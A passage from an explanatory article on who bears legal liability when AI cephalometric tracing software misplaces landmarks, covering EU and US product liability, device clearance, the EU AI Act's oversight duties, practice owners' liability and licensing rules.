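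- A product would fail if its maker could reasonably have reduced the risk without losing the product's benefits. A patient might argue that the program had calculated how uncertain the root end was but didn't show this to the orthodontist.
- A product would also fail if it was materially riskier than others then available with similar benefits. Comparisons like Lee and colleagues' test of four programs on the same images could then become evidence in court.

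According to Mondaq, the principles probably would not change the outcome for most medical devices, because regulators have already weighed their risks and benefits. That objection is stronger when a regulator has examined a product's clinical results in detail than when it has cleared tracing software because the software is similar to an older product.

When a patient faces exceptional difficulty in proving a defect, the maker would have to choose between accepting the alleged defect and trying to prove that the product wasn't defective. If it accepted, damages would start at 50%, or £20,000 on a claim worth £40,000. But the Commission doesn't propose a presumption of causation, although it asks for views on one, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). The woman would therefore still have to prove that the correct angle would have saved her teeth, which is the weakest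 part of her case.

### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Jorstad (2020), in *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine*, described liability for AI diagnosis as a question without precedent. Even if a court treats software as a product, many states judge its design by whether a reasonable and safer alternative existed. That is close to asking whether the maker was careless, and the patient would need an expert to answer it.

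The learned intermediary rule can also protect the maker. Under it, a company that sells a prescription drug or medical device normally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the clinician. If the maker told the orthodontist that its software often misplaces incisor root ends, the patient probably can't hold it liable for not warning her directly. But a vague warning may not be adequate, and the rule doesn't protect the maker from a claim that the design was defective.

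A software licence that tells clinicians to check every landmark can be evidence that the developer warned them. It can't waive a patient's claim, because she never agreed to it, but a similar term helped the developer in the Alabama heart-screening case.

Regulatory clearance gives a maker less protection from lawsuits than full approval does. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) demanding premarket approval. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) generally allows such claims when a device reached the market through the usual 510(k) route.

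### What certification and clearance show

In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent notified body must then examine the maker's quality system and technical documents, and its four-digit number appears beside the CE mark. Some older products that their makers certified without outside review are still on sale under transitional rules, so a missing number is a reason to ask the maker which class applies.

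The FDA clears a device for a stated intended use. For Dolphin Imaging, this is to store and present patient images in dental practices and to assist with diagnosis and treatment planning, with results that depend on interpretation by trained and licensed practitioners. The intended use therefore relies on a clinician reviewing the output, but it sets no limit on how far a landmark can be from its true position. In the studies described earlier, an examiner placed Dolphin's landmarks by hand, so a clinic buying an automatic program should check that the program's own clearance covers automatic placement.

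A clearance also applies to a particular version. Makers normally need a new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, although the FDA can approve a plan for specified changes in advance. A clinic can ask whether its program has such a plan and what the maker may change under it.

### Recalls and fault reports

A recall doesn't always remove a product from use. For software, it can be an update that corrects a fault.

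American makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. EU makers normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for the most severe ones. Losing four healthy teeth because of a software error would arguably be a serious injury, since the damage is permanent.

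Hospitals in the United States also have to report such injuries, but the FDA's rules exempt dentists' offices. A clinic can search the FDA's databases for its program, but finding no reports is weak evidence that the program is safe. Orthodontists have no duty to report a misplaced landmark that they correct, and they won't know to report one that they accept by mistake. The maker may never hear of an injury unless the patient complains.

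### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Product liability compensates people after they are hurt, whereas the EU AI Act is meant to prevent the harm. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret and override its output. Makers must also help users stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information for human decisions.

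For cephalometric software, this might mean showing the landmarks before the angles and letting the clinician hide or move each point. A program that provides only a finished table of measurements would be hard to reconcile with the article. But an on-screen warning might satisfy the wording about automation bias without changing what clinicians do, since even physicians with 20 hours of AI training followed wrong advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

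Article 26 applies to organisations that use high-risk systems, including dental practices. They have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A practice would probably breach this duty if it left all corrections to an untrained assistant or didn't let an associate reject the software's tracing.

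Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto point out in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (2025) that Article 14 gives little guidance on how oversight should work in practice. They also warn that the oversight duty could make it easier to blame the clinician, even when the clinic has made meaningful oversight impossible.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These dates replace the ones given in *IA et responsabilité*, which were 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in general and 2027 for medical devices. The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage. The August 2028 date is for products that already need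 outside certification, including most medical devices, so it applies to cephalometric software in class IIa or higher. Software that needs no outside certification isn't high-risk on this ground.

The rules for medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply directly.

In Northern Ireland, the EU's AI Act applies only to AI that is closely integrated with a physical product, according to a government statement quoted in The News International's *EU AI rules to apply in Northern Ireland*. A browser-based tracing program in Belfast would therefore probably fall outside the Act, but it would come under the EU's product liability rules.

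### Practice owners

An employer is usually liable for negligence that employees commit in the course of their work, so a patient can normally sue the practice if an employed orthodontist signs an unchecked tracing. Many dentists are self-employed, but the practice owner can still be liable for their negligence. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the English Court of Appeal held that a practice owner had a duty to ensure that patients received careful treatment, and could not pass that duty on to the self-employed dentists who treated them.

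Owners can also be negligent themselves. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that introduces accurate software, reduces its physicians to checking the output and gives them more patients. Most of the physicians would probably then accept whatever the software produced, because they would have so little time. An orthodontic practice could create the same problem by scheduling ten minutes to check 20 tracings, or 30 seconds each. Correcting a tracing took 75 seconds in Ye and colleagues' study. If a patient were harmed, the schedule would be good evidence that the owner had made proper checking impossible.

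### Licensing bodies and American rules on reviewing AI

Licensing bodies can act even if a patient can't prove that an error changed the treatment. They consider whether the practitioner is fit to practise. They can impose conditions, or suspend or withdraw the licence, but they don't normally award compensation. An orthodontist who signs "landmarks reviewed" without opening the image has made a false record, which a licensing body may treat more seriously than a measurement error.

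Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis but explicitly requires them to act within their licence, review the records created with it and tell patients that they use it. The definition of practitioner is broad enough to include orthodontists, and classifying a patient's jaw relationship is plausibly a diagnostic use. But the review must meet standards set by the Texas Medical Board, which doesn't license dentists, so it is unclear what an orthodontist's review must involve.

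A federal rule sometimes mentioned alongside such laws, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It applies to healthcare providers that receive federal funding, for example through Medicaid. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not require a clinician to review each output. It could still matter in orthodontics, because some programs choose cephalometric norms by sex, age or ethnic group. A practice covered by the rule should know which norms its program uses and why.

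### Should makers carry more of the liability?

The best argument for making software companies pay is that they can correct errors that individual clinics can't. If a program's ANB is a degree too high on average, the maker can fix it once for every patient. Otherwise, each clinic has to discover the error by re-tracing dozens of images. Dental Protection argues that strict liability would give makers more reason to invest in safer design and continued testing. It also expects dentists to adopt AI more readily if they know who will pay when it fails.

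Makers could respond by adding warnings instead of improving the software. A warning to review all 40 landmarks costs the maker almost nothing and shifts the blame to an orthodontist who may have two minutes for the whole tracing. Courts could discourage this by asking whether the warning identified the landmarks most likely to be wrong and whether a clinician could realistically follow it.

Clinicians might also check less if they expected the maker to pay. The EU rules limit this risk because clinicians remain liable for negligence, although patients may prefer to sue the maker if that is easier. None of the experiments on automation bias varied who would be liable, so they can't show how much liability affects clinicians' checking. They do suggest that much of the failure to catch errors isn't deliberate. The radiologists who missed cancers in Taib and colleagues' study had no reason to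 think that someone else would take the blame. Increasing the legal pressure on clinicians, or reducing it somewhat, may therefore affect errors less than either side of the debate expects.

Practice owners are more likely to respond to liability, because they deliberately decide staffing and appointment times. If the maker paid for every error, an owner would have less reason to schedule enough time for checking. That is a good reason to keep the owner liable even when the software is defective.

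A white paper that Dental Protection supports suggests that, until the law changes, AI tools should provide information instead of recommendations. This would help with software that recommends extracting two premolars, but an IMPA measurement is already only information, and the woman lost her teeth because hers was wrong.

It would be sensible to divide liability according to what each party could have prevented. The software maker should be liable for systematic errors, hidden faults and limitations it didn't disclose. The orthodontist should be liable for a visibly misplaced point if permanent treatment depended on it, and the practice owner for a schedule that left no time to check. The woman's case involves at least two of these parties, so she should be able to recover her full loss from any one of those involved and leave them to divide the cost.
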